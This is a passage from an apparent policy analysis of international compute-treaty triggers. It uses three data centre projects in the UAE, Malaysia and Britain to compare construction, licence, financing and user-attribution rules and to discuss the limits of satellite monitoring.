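| Operation | Not confirmed | By 22 January 2026; no lead time; right | Not fired; no false alarm |

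Visible construction performs best as a trigger. Waiting for it would have shortened the warning by less than three weeks in the UAE and avoided a false alarm in Britain. The reduction would be larger where a developer announces a site long before it can build. G42 could start quickly because it had state backing.

Malaysia is the only one of the three countries where a project has clearly crossed the threshold, but announcements and licences would have been least useful there. A treaty that relied on these documents would have moved the UAE and Britain to the higher tier, though neither has a confirmed large cluster among these projects, and would have missed Malaysia. Satellite images would have shown the Malaysian buildings, but analysts would also have needed to work out that they were for AI.

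### Changing one assumption at a time

| Changed assumption | UAE | Malaysia | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 200,000 | Same dates, with less certainty about the licence | Still crosses by January 2026 | Announcement no longer fires |
| Only financed phases count | First 200 MW counts if spending is enough evidence | Fires in May 2025 | Nothing fires |
| Compute counts towards the user's state | Nearly all moves to the United States | Users mostly unknown | Nearly all moves to the United States |

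**A higher threshold.** Doubling the threshold removes the British false alarm, since the planned total never exceeded 146,600. The UAE still crosses it, but only narrowly. Epoch AI's power estimates can be off by a factor of 1.4, so its figure of 253,000 H100-equivalents might be as low as about 181,000. The licence result also becomes less certain, because Washington's October approvals would have to cover another 112,500 H100-equivalents on top of G42's allowance, or about $2.3 billion of equipment. The approvals were for "several billion" dollars' worth of chips, which is probably enough. The January estimate for Malaysia, 282,000, is also above the higher threshold, and the site has roughly doubled since then.

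**Financed phases only.** This change helps in Britain, where Nscale had raised money as a company but no financing on record was tied to Loughton. It works less well in Malaysia. DayOne secured about $3.5 billion for its Johor sites in May 2025, according to a company release. Since its tenants normally supply the chips, the money would mainly pay for buildings and power. Epoch AI estimates that these cost $12 billion per gigawatt, so the money would cover about 290 MW, more than the 190 MW in the four buildings that took the site over the threshold. A financing rule would therefore have fired about eight months before January 2026, a month too late even for a well-prepared state.

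Lenders doubled the Johor financing with another loan on 13 October 2026, according to The Business Times' *DayOne's Johor data centre project gets RM15 billion boost in financing*. Epoch AI counts the last four buildings as operational from 2 October, 11 days earlier. Part of the first loan may have paid for those buildings.

The record has no dated loan for the UAE data centre itself. The clearest financing is for power, including $980 million for a gas plant to supply data centres. A rule that required a loan agreement would have missed a site where more than 5,000 people were already working in December 2025. If the treaty accepted visible spending as proof of finance, the first 200 MW would count and the other 800 MW would not.

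**The user's state.** If compute counts towards the user's state, none of the three host countries clearly graduates. G42 (2025) describes Stargate UAE as a cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI, so its compute would count towards the United States, which is already far above the threshold. Microsoft's chips at Loughton and OpenAI's share of Stargate UK would also count towards the United States. That leaves Britain with at most the 4,600 chips of the Nvidia cloud service.

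This result depends on what "user" means. Nscale planned Stargate UK for "sovereign workloads", and Loughton was to provide Microsoft's cloud services across Britain. If the user is the British customer rather than the American company serving it, the chips stay in Britain's total. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* similarly quotes Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, on connecting every Emirati government agency to AI models through the site.

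Malaysia's case may involve three layers of users. One known tenant, Speedmatrix, rents 18 MW from DayOne. Its owner, the Singapore company Megaspeed, gives Chinese customers remote access to Nvidia chips (The Straits Times, *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*). If all 18 MW were at Nusajaya, they would be less than 4% of the site. DayOne doesn't publish who uses the rest. Chinese demand could be a large part of it, since the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, thinks remote access may supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

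Construction still works better than announcement as a trigger for the UAE and Malaysia at the higher threshold. This mostly holds under the financing test too, provided that spending counts as finance. Britain's false alarm, by contrast, disappears under each of the three changes. Any host-state result could change if the treaty attributes compute to users, so the drafters have to settle attribution before they compare triggers.

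### What three public projects leave out

These are three publicised projects in countries that buy foreign chips openly, and their backers wanted the attention. Ministers in London promoted Loughton as part of a national AI strategy, and both DayOne and Nscale were preparing to sell shares in the United States. The construction rule worked well in these cases, but that is little evidence of how it would work against a state that hides smuggled or domestic chips in an existing warehouse.

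The evidence is also limited for open projects. Epoch AI supplied the construction dates for both the UAE and Malaysia, using one high-resolution image of the UAE site, two of the Malaysian site, and other sources. Only the Malaysian forecast has come true. If Stargate UAE opens a year late, the forward-looking rules will have put the UAE in the upper tier about 24 to 30 months before it crosses the threshold.

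Future Emirati sites may be harder to see even if the government has nothing to hide. After Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, officials began to consider spreading the 5 GW campus over several locations and building some of it underground, six people told Reuters. A national total would still include the same chips, but inspectors would have more sites to find and satellites would show less of them. Publishing coordinates also carries a real danger. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight."

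Malaysia is the closest case to a test of concealment. The buildings at Nusajaya were visible for years, but the owners of the chips inside were unknown. In November 2026, Washington put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist amid allegations that it had diverted Nvidia chips to China. DayOne has since told lenders that it will end Speedmatrix's contracts within 90 days. A treaty body relying on overhead imagery would have seen no change at the site before or after these events.
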